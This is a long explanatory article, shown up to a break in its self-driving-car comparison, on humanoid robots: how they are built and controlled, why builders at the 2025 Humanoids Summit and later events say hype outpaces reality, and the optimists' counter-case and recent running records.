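# Why humanoid robot builders say hype is running ahead of reality

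## What a humanoid robot is and how it is controlled

Humanoid robots have a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and are built to work in places designed for people. Their makers agree that the machines have improved quickly but disagree about how soon one will do an ordinary job. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, spoke in March 2025 of a "few-years-away problem"; six months later the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*.

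Engineers have no settled definition of "humanoid". *What Makes Humanoids Different?* (DeHart, 2025) quotes a 2019 textbook that notes this and lists what people expect of such a machine: that it works autonomously in various settings, does a broad range of physical tasks, communicates with people, touches them without endangering them, and uses tools made for human hands. A warehouse humanoid that works behind a barrier would not meet all of these expectations. A study group of the engineering body IEEE gave up on a definition because requiring any single trait would exclude too many machines, while accepting "any human-like characteristic" would include too many, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). The group's survey covered more than 160 models from over 120 companies, including some on wheels, with an average height of 163 centimetres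 and weight of 66 kilograms.

The usual argument for the human shape is that stairs, handles and levers already suit it. The larger aim, as the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) describes it, is a robot that can perform many tasks instead of one. Such a general-purpose robot can take on new tasks without anyone re-engineering it for each. But a robot with two legs and two hands may still be able to do only one job.

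Among the American makers, Agility Robotics builds the warehouse robot Digit, Tesla builds Optimus, Apptronik builds Apollo, and Figure AI has robots on assembly lines. Boston Dynamics, majority-owned by the carmaker Hyundai, makes Atlas. 1X is preparing a light humanoid for homes. The main Chinese makers are Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, and Chinese companies account for almost all the humanoids now shipping, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Agility's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 5 November 2026, according to Rojas's *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (2026). The company must now publish its accounts, which most of its American rivals do not have to do.

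### The body

Each powered joint has an actuator. In most humanoids this is an electric motor, commonly with a gear reducer that trades speed for turning force, or torque (Li, Yang and colleagues, *A comprehensive review on humanoid robots*, 2026). Hips and knees carry the body, so they need stronger motors than the arms. On Lightbot 0, a 90-centimetre-tall research humanoid in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), the waist and leg motors deliver up to 45 newton-metres of torque and the arm motors 15. Encoders measure the angle of each joint. A balance sensor in the pelvis, similar to the one that rotates a phone's screen, measures tilt and rotation, and cameras sit in the head, chest or wrists.

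All of this runs on a battery that doesn't last long. According to Boston Dynamics' sales sheet for Atlas (2026), the robot runs for four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and can swap its own battery in three minutes.

Hands vary more than any other part. Digit's are closer to grippers or claws (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Other robots have jointed fingers moved by small motors or cable "tendons", and Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palms. Roboticists use "dexterity" to mean the ability to grasp, turn and use objects with the hands, including by touch.

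A body's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A human-like arm usually has seven. On the Duke Humanoid V2, the example in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026), the shoulder turns in three directions, the elbow bends in one and the wrist turns in three. Putting a hand at a chosen point takes three degrees of freedom, and turning it to a chosen angle takes three more. The seventh lets the elbow move out of the way while the hand stays in place. The research version of Digit in *Humanoid SRL* (2026) has four in each arm, which is enough to hold a box from both sides but too few to turn a gripper to any chosen angle at any chosen point.

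The Fourier GR-1, one of two robots in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), has 32 motors: six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist and three in the head. Two hands with six motors each bring the total to 44. Atlas has 56. More motors give a robot a wider choice of movements but not necessarily more skill, and there are more of them to wear out and for the software to coordinate.

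A table stands without power because its centre of mass lies above the area between its feet. A walking robot shifts that area with every step and needs working motors to stay balanced, so it can fall onto someone nearby if it loses power. Builders therefore often talk about cooperative safety, a robot's ability to work among people without a fence or other barrier. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, told The Robot Report that it is "the critical unlock for scaled humanoid adoption".

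### Programmes, operators and learning

The oldest way to control a robot is with a fixed programme, in which an engineer sets out the movements in advance and the rules for when to make each one. Industrial arms work well this way because the factory brings the same part to the same place every time. Older walking robots relied on similarly explicit calculations. Their software planned each step so that the ground's upward push acted at a point beneath the foot, where it could not tip the robot over. Li and colleagues judge such methods effective for basic walking but limited in speed and in coping with changed surroundings. Fixed programmes also take a lot of work to develop. Shelton (2026), another of Agility's founders, told a US Senate subcommittee that before the recent advances in AI, a skilled engineer needed many months to develop each new application.

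In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. *OpenHLM* (2026) did this with Unitree's G1 robot, using a virtual-reality headset, two handheld controllers and two leg trackers. Software works out the operator's posture from the relative positions of these five devices and converts it into movements that fit the robot's body. The headset shows the view from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and triggers on the controllers open and close its grippers. When finger movements matter, operators can wear more equipment, such as the motion-capture suit and sensor gloves that *HumDex* (2026) used.

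Companies teleoperate robots either to have a person do a job through the machine or to collect demonstration data. Demonstration data are recordings of people doing tasks, or steering robots through them, that a robot learns to imitate.

Learned behaviour comes from a neural network, which roboticists call a policy, rather than from movements that a programmer has written out. The network takes in sensor readings and sends commands to the motors many times a second. Training adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrations it was given or earns a high score by trial and error.

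Robots in use often combine these methods. Prather and Keller's study proposes a scale for how far learning governs a robot's behaviour. At level 0, the robot follows pre-programmed rules; at level 2, a learned policy chooses the actions and conventional software carries them out; at level 4, learning governs the whole chain and continues during operation. A person may also stand by to take over at any level. Calling a robot "autonomous" therefore says very little. It is more useful to describe autonomy as the share of a task the robot completes without a person steering or rescuing it. An intervention is any occasion when someone must correct, restart or take over from the robot. A ninety-second clip may not show whether a robot needs one intervention a shift or one every ten minutes.

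### Why dancing came before dishwashing

At China's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026, Unitree's robots performed spins and backflips among human dancers. A year earlier, the robots at the gala walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, while the fastest robot in 2025 took more than 20. Understanding AI (2026), which describes both events, warns against taking them as a sign that useful work is close, because most physical work consists of handling objects.

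The difference lies largely in where a robot can practise. In a simulator, which is a physics program, a virtual copy of the robot can fall any number of times without breaking, and practice runs thousands of times faster than in a laboratory. *Handroid* (2026) describes two ways for a policy to learn to walk, either by imitating recorded motions or by earning rewards for following commands. Engineers also randomly vary quantities such as friction and weight so that the policy does not depend on the simulator's exact numbers. Some mismatch with the physical world always remains, which roboticists call the reality gap.

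For walking and dancing, the gap has proved small enough to overcome. "The floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. Most of what moves is the robot's own body, and its makers know the length and weight of every part.

A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water respond differently to the same grip, and picking up an object can change its shape as well as its position. To simulate picking up the bag, a simulator would have to reproduce how a fingertip sticks and slips, how the bag crumples and how its contents shift. A small error in any of these can determine whether the robot holds the bag or drops it. Practice with real objects avoids this problem, but it can't run faster than real time, and someone has to tidy up between attempts.

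In Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), the journalist James Vincent credited Nvidia's director of robotics with a phrase for this imbalance, the "blind gymnast", meaning a robot that can do a perfect backflip but cannot adapt to its surroundings. The phrase fits a rehearsed routine, but it fits recent research on walking less well, because Lightbot 0 does parkour using a depth camera pointed at the ground just ahead of its feet, with no outside tracking. Even so, the robot is using the camera to see terrain, which does not crumple or slide when the robot touches it.

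Much of the hope for getting robots to handle objects now rests on the vision-language-action model, or VLA, an AI model that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, which can recognise a cup and interpret "put the cup in the sink". They then train it on demonstration data until it produces movements as well as words. Google's RT-2 was an early example. A smaller successor, OpenVLA, was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, according to Li and colleagues. The hard test for any VLA is whether it can succeed with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data, which is called generalisation. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that current VLA robots can do complex tasks they have met before and will very probably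 fail on others. Researchers disagree about whether more data would solve this.

### From a video to a worker

News reports often use the same words for very different achievements, as Vincent complained. At least four need to be distinguished: a staged video or show, a pilot, a paid deployment, and a general-purpose worker.

At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks to guests, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told the audience that this was "not a canned video". The robots were performing live, but people were apparently controlling them remotely, according to Understanding AI. The event showed that Tesla's hardware could make a bartender's movements, but not whether its software could direct them. A recorded clip shows even less, because viewers can't tell how many attempts failed before the successful one or whether the footage was sped up.

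A pilot is a limited trial at a customer's site. In October 2025 Boston Dynamics took a research model of Atlas to a Hyundai factory in Georgia, where it sorted roof racks for the assembly line without a person steering it, according to The Decoder, which cites CBS News. Unlike a robot on a film set, it had to handle real parts in a working plant. But such a trial does not show whether the robot could keep going for months, or whether its work is worth the price. Hyundai was also not a neutral judge, since it owns 88 per cent of Boston Dynamics.

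In a deployment, the robot does routine paid work. An early example is Agility's contract with the logistics company GXO. Fortune (2024) reported that Digit was loading conveyors under a multi-year agreement and already bringing in monthly revenue. Under this arrangement, known as Robots-as-a-Service (RaaS), the customer pays a regular fee for a robot that its maker still owns and maintains. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives a rate of about $8,500 a month for the next version of Digit. Payment is better evidence that a robot is useful than a video is, because a customer who gets no use from the robot has a reason to stop paying. But the maker may still be losing money, and staff may still have to intervene often. Payment for one task also doesn't show that the robot can do others. Digit specialises in moving bins and totes, the reusable plastic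 boxes in which warehouses and factories move goods, and a buyer couldn't conclude from a perfect record with totes that the same robot could pack a suitcase.

No maker has yet shown a general-purpose humanoid worker. The IFR's position paper, as excerpted in Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, described humanoids with a dedicated purpose as "much closer to deployment". Understanding AI found that companies now choose jobs with too much variation for conventional automation but not too much for current AI, and that each site typically takes a lot of preparation. Robots may now be starting to need less of it. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. But someone would still have to demonstrate every task, and a job involves more than one short task. It would be more persuasive if a robot did several unfamiliar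 jobs at a site its makers had never seen, at a useful speed and with few interventions.

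## The builders who urge caution

Several robot builders have said that a general-purpose humanoid is further off than investors expect. Their best-known remarks come from the Humanoids Summit, a trade conference held on 11 and 12 December 2025 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. Sean McLain reported them in the Wall Street Journal on 28 December, under the headline "Even the Companies Making Humanoid Robots Think They're Overhyped", and other outlets then repeated them. The fullest summary, by TechSpot, puts investment in humanoid start-ups at roughly $5 billion in 2025.

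*Humanoids Summit*, a field report by the consultant Dominik Boemer for humanoid.guide, reports that the summit drew about 2,000 people from 40 countries and 60 exhibitors. Its organiser, Modar Alaoui, is a venture capitalist who set out to build enthusiasm for humanoids. Although the audience had reason to want good news, O'Brien (2025), in *Even in Silicon Valley, skepticism looms over robots*, found plenty of doubt there. People kept bringing up the critical essay by Rodney Brooks, who did not attend, and nobody was there to speak for Tesla's Optimus.

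### What they said in Mountain View

Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told the Journal that the company had been trying to work out how to "make a humanoid robot that does useful work", not just a humanoid. He distinguished moving boxes in a warehouse or factory from the work of a robot butler. According to the passage reproduced in Silicon Florist's *Agility Robotics tempers optimism around everyday robots*, a robot butler was beyond the industry's current abilities because today's robots are too unreliable for complex tasks. In a talk at the summit, he listed configurability, reliability and safety as the qualities that make a humanoid fit to deploy.

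Nicolaus Radford, chief executive of Persona AI, used a keynote to ask for realistic "adoption timelines". Persona is developing a humanoid to weld ships. According to the extracts in *Humanoid robots. Again*, Radford chose that job because the danger makes welders hard to recruit, and he too thought the market for robot butlers was further off. Ship welding is skilled work, so his caution didn't rule out robots doing difficult jobs. He seems to have been looking for a customer with a strong enough reason to put up with an early machine.

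The most quoted line came from Kaan Dogrusoz, a former Apple engineer who runs Weave Robotics: "Full bipedal humanoids are the Newtons of our times." The Newton, Apple's 1990s handheld computer, was full of bugs and became a public joke, and Steve Jobs discontinued it after returning to the company. Gizmodo's *Something Is Making Humanoid Robot Makers Worry* (2025) took the comparison as a warning that makers might sell a lot of people a useless product. But Dogrusoz also praised the field's technical work and talent, and complained only that humanoids "are not yet well defined products". The idea behind the Newton was sound, and smartphones made it work about a decade later. On that reading, the humanoid is a good idea that has arrived before the technology it needs. The comparison doesn't help estimate how long that technology will take, because nobody in the mid-1990s could have predicted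 from the Newton's faults when smartphones would arrive.

Isaac Qureshi, chief executive of Gatlin Robotics, used a virtual-reality headset to steer a cleaning robot as it scrubbed a brick wall. He said the company would slowly teach it dusting, surface cleaning, emptying bins and finally toilets, which he called "a big North Star". Jeff Mahler, chief technology officer of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, expected humanoids to solve some niche problems but thought people expecting a revolution soon were mistaken. Cosima du Pasquier, who had founded Haptica Robotics a week earlier to give robots a sense of touch, said the field had "a very, very big hill to climb".

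Another speaker, Max Goncharov of RemBrain, thought the industry was too attached to the human shape. Ani Kelkar, who also spoke, advises companies as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and doesn't build robots himself. He noted that the machine is only a small part of the cost of deploying a robot, and said that people who imagined a robot that could do everything in the house were making "a big extrapolation from watching videos of robots doing laundry".

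McLain's article drew on only part of what people said that week. Boemer's report on the same two days describes significant advances clearing the way for commercial use. The Chinese company Galbot announced that its robots were working in about 100 pharmacy warehouses. A European company called Humanoid said it had more than 19,500 pre-orders and had completed six proofs of concept during 2025, so few customers had tried the machine. Alaoui himself said of humanoids becoming normal that "the question is really just how long it will take". Velagapudi and Radford could have agreed with that, but they differ from the enthusiasts over how long it will take and what a robot must be able to do before anyone should count it as finished.

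### The same warnings in 2026

At the Robotics Summit in Boston in late May 2026, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said that most of the humanoids people see are either teleoperated or follow "very specific paths and chores". *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, a report on the event, cites Neo, 1X's home robot, as an example. 1X launched it as "consumer-ready" in October 2025, but a person standing off to the side was steering it.

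Xinrui Bi of AgiBot said in Boston that humanoids could not yet run fully on their own at scale "because there is not enough data". AgiBot is one of the largest humanoid makers and advertises robots that greet visitors, serve them coffee and show them round. According to *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, John Black of Brain Corp worried instead that vision-language-action models can act differently in what looks like the same situation, and that even their developers can't fully see why. He judged them "nowhere close to reaching the safety levels required". More data might make such a model fail less often, but it would not by itself let engineers rule out a failure by inspecting the model.

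On 13 June five heads of Chinese robotics start-ups, each worth more than 10 billion yuan, discussed their industry at a conference in Beijing. According to Huxiu's *5位百亿估值具身智能公司CEO的共识与分歧* (2026), all five considered data the most important problem at the moment. Han Fengtao, who runs Spirit AI, said that companies were raising money mainly to build up reserves for training large models, and that the business model was still to come. Liu Dong of Xingyuanzhi said that about 70 per cent of funding serves as a reserve and the other 30 per cent is for commercial use.

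Han also scored the technology on a scale where 100 was an ideal "Iron Man" robot. The best robot arms got about 50, wheeled bases 40, four-legged robots 30 and two-legged robots 15. Dexterous hands got perhaps 5, and AI perhaps 3. The scores are one man's impressions rather than measurements, but they show where a builder thinks the weak points are. Despite the low scores, Han was one of the few on the panel who thought the hardware was mature enough for a large market at this stage, and he expected AI to climb quickly from 3 to 30 or even 50.

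Zhou Yong, whose company LinkerBot makes robotic hands, proposed a more useful measure, the time it takes to get a robot working on a new project in a new place. He said this took six months to a year when engineers had to rewrite the code, and may take one or two months with learned models. He hoped to reduce it to a week next, and eventually to a day for jobs such as carrying and sorting. Customers could check these numbers, which is rare in this field. Xu Huazhe, who is developing robots for homes, pointed out at the same meeting that anyone with a computer can test a chatbot, but hardly anyone has a robot at home to test a company's new model on.

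Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, gave an interview in July just after announcing that the company would go public. OODA Loop's *This humanoid robotics company is going public* reproduces the opening of the interview article, which calls Johnson "surprisingly measured" compared with better-funded rivals. Küstür (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics halka açılıyor, Digit öne çıkıyor* that Agility described home robots as a still-distant goal.

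Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August that the industry's "ChatGPT moment" was two to three years away at the earliest and five or even ten at the latest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* that Unitree had gone public that same week and its shares had risen 460 per cent. Wang said the moment would come when a robot could be put in a home or another place it had never seen and manage about 80 per cent of tasks from spoken or written instructions alone.

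A senior executive at Hyundai, the majority owner of Boston Dynamics, said that Boston Dynamics was unlikely to go public in 2027 because it had yet to deploy its Atlas robot at scale and was still unprofitable, according to KSL's *IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026). The Humanoids Summit returned to Silicon Valley in the first week of December 2026 and drew about 3,000 people. Its programme covered production, safety standards and real-world uses, according to EconoTimes' *Humanoid Robotics Summit Draws 3,000 as Industry Targets Commercial Use* (2026).

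### The argument behind the warnings

Taken together, the builders' remarks imply that humanoids capable of general work are years away. Humanoids can already do some narrow, repetitive jobs, they say, but each further task needs new engineering or new data, and customers will not depend on a robot until it is reliable.

Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* makes the most detailed case for caution. The company began with moving totes and with loading and unloading pallets because these jobs are simple and the surroundings hardly change. In a home, conditions can change from minute to minute and there are far more chores. Chatbot developers could draw on an enormous amount of text already online, but no comparable data exists for the forces, joint limits and contacts involved in moving a body. Robot companies therefore have to produce their own, and Agility says that each batch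 must be "specific to the unique actions" the robot will perform.

Even if every task needs its own new work, the wait need not be long. Suppose a robot has to learn fifty household chores one after another, and learning one doesn't help with the next. At Zhou's one or two months each, it would need between four and eight years. At a day each, it would need less than two months. If learning one chore makes the next one easier, even the slower rate would improve over time. The cautious builders' argument therefore also depends on the work per task staying large, and Zhou's figures suggest that it has already fallen a good deal. Agility's own people do not entirely agree about the remedy. The company argues in its essay for much more data, while its co-founder Jonathan Hurst has called the idea that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports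 Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026).

The point about reliability is harder to answer. Agility writes that a robot that works 95 per cent of the time is not good enough for a home. If a chore has ten steps, and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time regardless of what happened before, the robot will finish without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. It might notice and correct some errors, but somebody has to deal with the rest.

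Whether a robot is good enough also depends on where it works. Agility admits that its robots fall over and that accidents happen. The company finds this acceptable behind a barrier with no people nearby, but it would not be acceptable in a home with a toddler. Agility can therefore sell robots for warehouses and still urge patience without contradicting itself.

The builders can't give a firm date for when humanoid robots will be ready, because they mostly have to guess how fast the robots are improving. Boemer told the Journal that there is no clear benchmark for how much training a robot would need to go from folding shirts to doing several household chores. Wang's estimate ranges from two to ten years, and an investor would act quite differently depending on which end of that range was right.

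Both camps compare humanoids with self-driving cars. Agility uses the comparison to recommend patience, because self-driving cars took years of data from large fleets even though a car only has to steer, speed up and slow down on a road. Alaoui finds the comparison encouraging. A 2014 prototype of Google's driverless car stood near the entrance to the 2025 summit, while robotaxis from Google's sister company Waymo were constantly driving the streets nearby. This history shows that a working prototype can become a service in about a decade, but not whether today's humanoids are as far along as the 2014 car was.

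A robot that passed Wang's 80 per cent test would still fail one task in five, which is far below Agility's standard for a home. If Wang and Agility are both right about their thresholds, a robot that a family could rely on would come some time after the breakthrough.

### What the speakers have to gain

Engineers who work with humanoid robots every day see the failed attempts that don't appear in finished videos, which is the best reason to listen to them. But nearly all of them are also selling something, and they tend to urge caution about what they don't sell.

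Agility is the clearest case. Johnson's view that home robots are distant does little harm to the company's business, since Agility has no home robot on sale and some of its rivals are promising one. The company is not cautious at all about warehouses. Johnson told investors in June 2026 that demand was "large and increasing", O'Brien reported. Black (2026) reports in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that Agility values its possible market in manufacturing and warehousing alone at $1 trillion, and has built a factory that could make 10,000 robots a year, although its contracts cover about 1,000.

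Other speakers have similar interests. Weave's robots were folding T-shirts in San Francisco laundromats when Dogrusoz dismissed full two-legged humanoids. In 2026 the company said it would take orders for an $8,000 robot that folds laundry at home, but not sheets, blankets or anything inside out, according to Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*. John Black of Brain Corp distrusts learned control, and the company sells robots that clean floors and check shelves. Du Pasquier told O'Brien that the first customers for a sense of touch were "really the people here", meaning the humanoid makers at the summit. Start-up founders who say that data is the great obstacle are also making a case for investors to give them more money to collect it.

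These builders may be sincere. Someone who believes in narrow robots will probably start a company that makes them, so the opinion may well have come before the commercial interest. But because they share that interest, agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent witnesses.

Makers also have a reason to promise less than they expect to deliver. Customers and shareholders react better when a company beats a modest forecast than when it misses an ambitious one. This reason is especially strong for a publicly traded company, which Unitree was when Wang spoke in August and Agility was about to become when Johnson spoke in July.

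Admissions that are awkward for the people making them deserve more weight. A Hyundai executive said that Boston Dynamics is unprofitable and has yet to deploy Atlas at scale, which has no obvious benefit for Hyundai. A representative of AgiBot, which sells humanoids, said that they can't yet work alone at scale. Wang's remarks were only partly awkward for Unitree. They could have hurt its share price, which had just multiplied, but the company can do good business without the breakthrough because researchers buy its relatively cheap robots to test their own software.

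Even the cautious builders' predicted dates deserve less trust than their accounts of what goes wrong. In March 2025 Johnson told an audience in Barcelona that robots would enter homes in the not-too-distant future, according to Mobile World Live's *Humanoid robots poised to enter the home* (2025). At the same trade show, Johnson expected Digit to leave its fenced work cell and work alongside people before the end of that year, as ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* reported. In June 2026 Hurst was still telling investors that upcoming versions of Digit would be able to do this. Agility plans to send the next version to customers in the first half of 2027.

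## The case that general-purpose humanoids are close

At the CES trade show in January 2026, reporters asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how long humanoid robots would take to match human ability. "This year," he answered, according to TechSpot (2026). Huang had said in January 2025 that a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was "around the corner," and a year later he said it was "nearly here," as Goldman notes in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics* (2026).

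In 2024, Elon Musk told an audience in Cannes that the humanoid robot Optimus would walk the dog, look after the house, mind the children, cook dinner and play the piano, according to Prof G Media. Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must obey human orders were an early influence on Musk, and they also influenced Brett Adcock, who founded and runs Figure AI.

The optimists acknowledge faults that the cautious builders describe. Huang said in the same session that "building a hand is hard" and that robots still lack a sense of touch. Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla still had to solve problems with Optimus's AI, mechanical design and durability, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). One aim was to keep a robot from wearing out after a month. The two camps differ mainly over pace. Huang expects whole-body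 movement to improve first, then grasping, then fine finger work, with little delay between them.

### Why customers would want them

Huang's argument begins with a shortage of workers. In a keynote in March 2025, he predicted that the world would be at least 50 million workers short by the end of the decade, and that employers would probably end up paying robots $50,000 a year instead, according to Benzinga. At that rate, employers would spend $2.5 trillion a year on 50 million robots, which helps explain why Huang thinks this could be the largest industry of all. By January 2026 he was calling robots "AI immigrants" who would do work "that maybe we decided not to do anymore", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'* (2026). Rev Lebaredian, a vice-president at Nvidia, said in a talk in December 2026 that American manufacturing had 3.8 million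 unfilled jobs, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"*.

A shortage of workers gives people a reason to buy a working robot but doesn't make one easier to build. An optimist can answer that demand attracts money and engineers, which do make it easier. Silicon Valley investors used to regard robots as complicated, expensive and "boring, honestly", the Humanoids Summit's organiser, Modar Alaoui, told O'Brien, but the AI boom changed their minds.

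Other critics worry that robots will take jobs that people still want. Huang replies that robots will make up for lost labour, so the economy will grow and employers will hire more people. This is plausible for a robot that can do only some jobs, but less convincing for the general-purpose worker he predicts, because that robot could also fill many of the new jobs.

Optimists value the human shape because it would let a robot work in places that already exist. Most other robots need a site adapted for them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 in *“不想打工”的人形机器人，在仓库里吃灰* (2026). If one design could work almost anywhere, its maker could also sell far more of it than of any specialised machine.

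Prof G Media objects that Amazon did very well by adapting its warehouses to its robots. The company bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, redesigned its warehouses over the next ten years, and now uses more than a million robots without heads, arms or legs. Defenders of humanoids reply that owners wouldn't have to rebuild their sites for humanoid robots. This argument is weak for a company as large as Amazon but stronger for a small workshop or a family home.

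### Why the skills might come quickly

Huang said at CES that developers now train software instead of programming it, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia says self-driving cars will be one of the world's biggest industries* (2026). Chatbots improved greatly as their developers used more data and computing power, and optimists expect robots to improve similarly. O'Brien reports that some of the advances that made chatbots good at language have already helped robots get better at physical tasks.

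Scientific American compares a language model to a person who has read every book on sailing but has never left dry land. That person can describe the wind and waves but has no physical sense of how to handle the sail. Nvidia generates some of the missing experience with Cosmos, a platform trained on large amounts of driving and robotics video. Cosmos produces virtual environments in which a robot's control software can practise unusual situations before the robot encounters them.

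On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced GR00T 2, a robot model built on Cosmos that learns hand skills from human demonstrations. 권 reports that the model succeeded at a task 95 per cent of the time after five demonstrations of it. Five demonstrations take very little work, which weakens the cautious builders' case. But Agility calls a 95 per cent success rate inadequate for a home, and the result concerns a task that someone had just shown the model.

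Optimists also point out that a company can train one policy and copy it to every robot with the same body, whereas each human welder has to learn the trade separately. Nvidia says that GR00T 2 can also transfer skills between robots with different bodies.

Tesla's cars collect driving data on the road, but the company has no robot fleet to do the same. It intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, Lambert reports. The robots will learn from observation, demonstrations, video, and trial and error, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

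An academy of this size could produce a lot of data quickly. 钛媒体 puts the industry's total from years of teleoperation at around 100,000 hours, which ten thousand robots practising ten hours a day would match in one day. But an hour of a robot practising by itself probably produces less useful data than an hour with a skilled operator. Robots in one building also practise with fewer kinds of kitchen, box and floor than robots spread across many sites.

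Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a cycle that could prevent such fleets from forming. Weak hardware yields little real-world data, so the AI models stay weak, customers find few uses for the robots, and the robots gather little data. Tesla's plan could break this cycle because the company would pay for the fleet before it had outside customers. The new production line in Fremont, California, is planned to reach 20,000 robots a week, enough to supply all of Tesla's academy in one week. However, Musk expects reaching that rate to take at least a year, and the academy will be of limited use if its robots wear out after a month.

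### Why the price might fall

Unitree provides the best evidence that humanoids get cheaper as companies make more of them. Its average price for a humanoid fell 72 per cent, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. Over the same period, its shipments rose from a few hundred a year to more than 5,500, according to 钛媒体. Its gross margin was about 60 per cent in 2025, so it was not simply selling at a loss to win customers. But an average price also falls when a company sells more of its smaller models, so these figures do not measure how much cheaper any particular robot became.

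Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year and hopes eventually to make ten million a year in Texas, 易 reports. For comparison, Tesla delivered about 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026. An Optimus has roughly 10,000 parts, and Musk says output can rise only as fast as the supply of the slowest part.

A robot that is cheap to buy may not be cheap to use. 钛媒体 estimates that the robot itself may account for only 40 to 60 per cent of the owner's total costs, with the rest going on changes to the site, training, technicians and downtime. Optimists can reply that a larger fleet spreads some of these costs across more robots. 钛媒体 accepts this for maintenance, but warns that a larger fleet also costs more to install.

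Ageing workforces, workplaces built for people and cheap manufacture would all be good reasons to want a capable humanoid even if nobody could build one for thirty years. They can attract investment that speeds up the work, but they aren't evidence that the remaining technical problems are small. The claim that such robots are close therefore depends mostly on the two arguments about learning.

### What the running records show

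Robots have improved fastest at whole-body movement, as Huang expected. On 19 April 2026 a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won the Beijing E-Town half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

The winner a year earlier took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only six of the 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Lightning averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, more than three times as fast as the 2025 winner, and navigated the course by itself. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds under remote control, but the scoring favoured robots that navigated for themselves. Lightning did crash into a barricade near the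 end and fall over, and people had to help it up.

Sprinting has improved quickly too, although accounts of the starting point differ. 钛媒体 reports that the 100-metre time at the World Humanoid Robot Games fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 9.32 in August 2026, while Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives the best 2025 time only as "over 12 seconds". Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a Tiangong Ultra robot opened the 2026 games with a run of 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Times fell further during the games, and the same model won the final on 26 August in 8.64 seconds, down from 8.86 the day before, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

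Some of these engineering achievements could help a robot at work. A fast-running robot needs powerful motors, a way to cool them, and software that corrects its balance very quickly. A robot that lifts boxes all day also has to keep its motors cool and stay upright. Honor built a liquid-cooling system for Lightning, and Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, suggested that some of the technology might transfer to other uses, much as competitions helped the early car industry.

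But a sprinting robot doesn't have to handle objects, and it only has to succeed once. A warehouse robot would have to stop in the right place, pick up the right box and repeat the job for hours. After the 100-metre final, several robots, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers. 钛媒体 reports that other robots at the games failed to recognise the starting signal and stood still.

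Jonathan Hurst, who sells warehouse robots, told the Associated Press that "true progress will be measured in warehouses and factories." Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, sees the half-marathon mainly as evidence of how well Chinese companies now make robot hardware. The games also included contests in logistics, hotel service and housework, and success rates in those events would be better evidence of useful work than the sprint times are.

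### The comparison with self-driving cars

Huang said at CES that self-driving cars would soon be one of the world's biggest industries and that other robots would soon follow. Alaoui, who used to work on systems that monitor drivers' attention, is encouraged that self-driving cars went from Google's prototype in 2014 to Waymo's robotaxis eleven years later.

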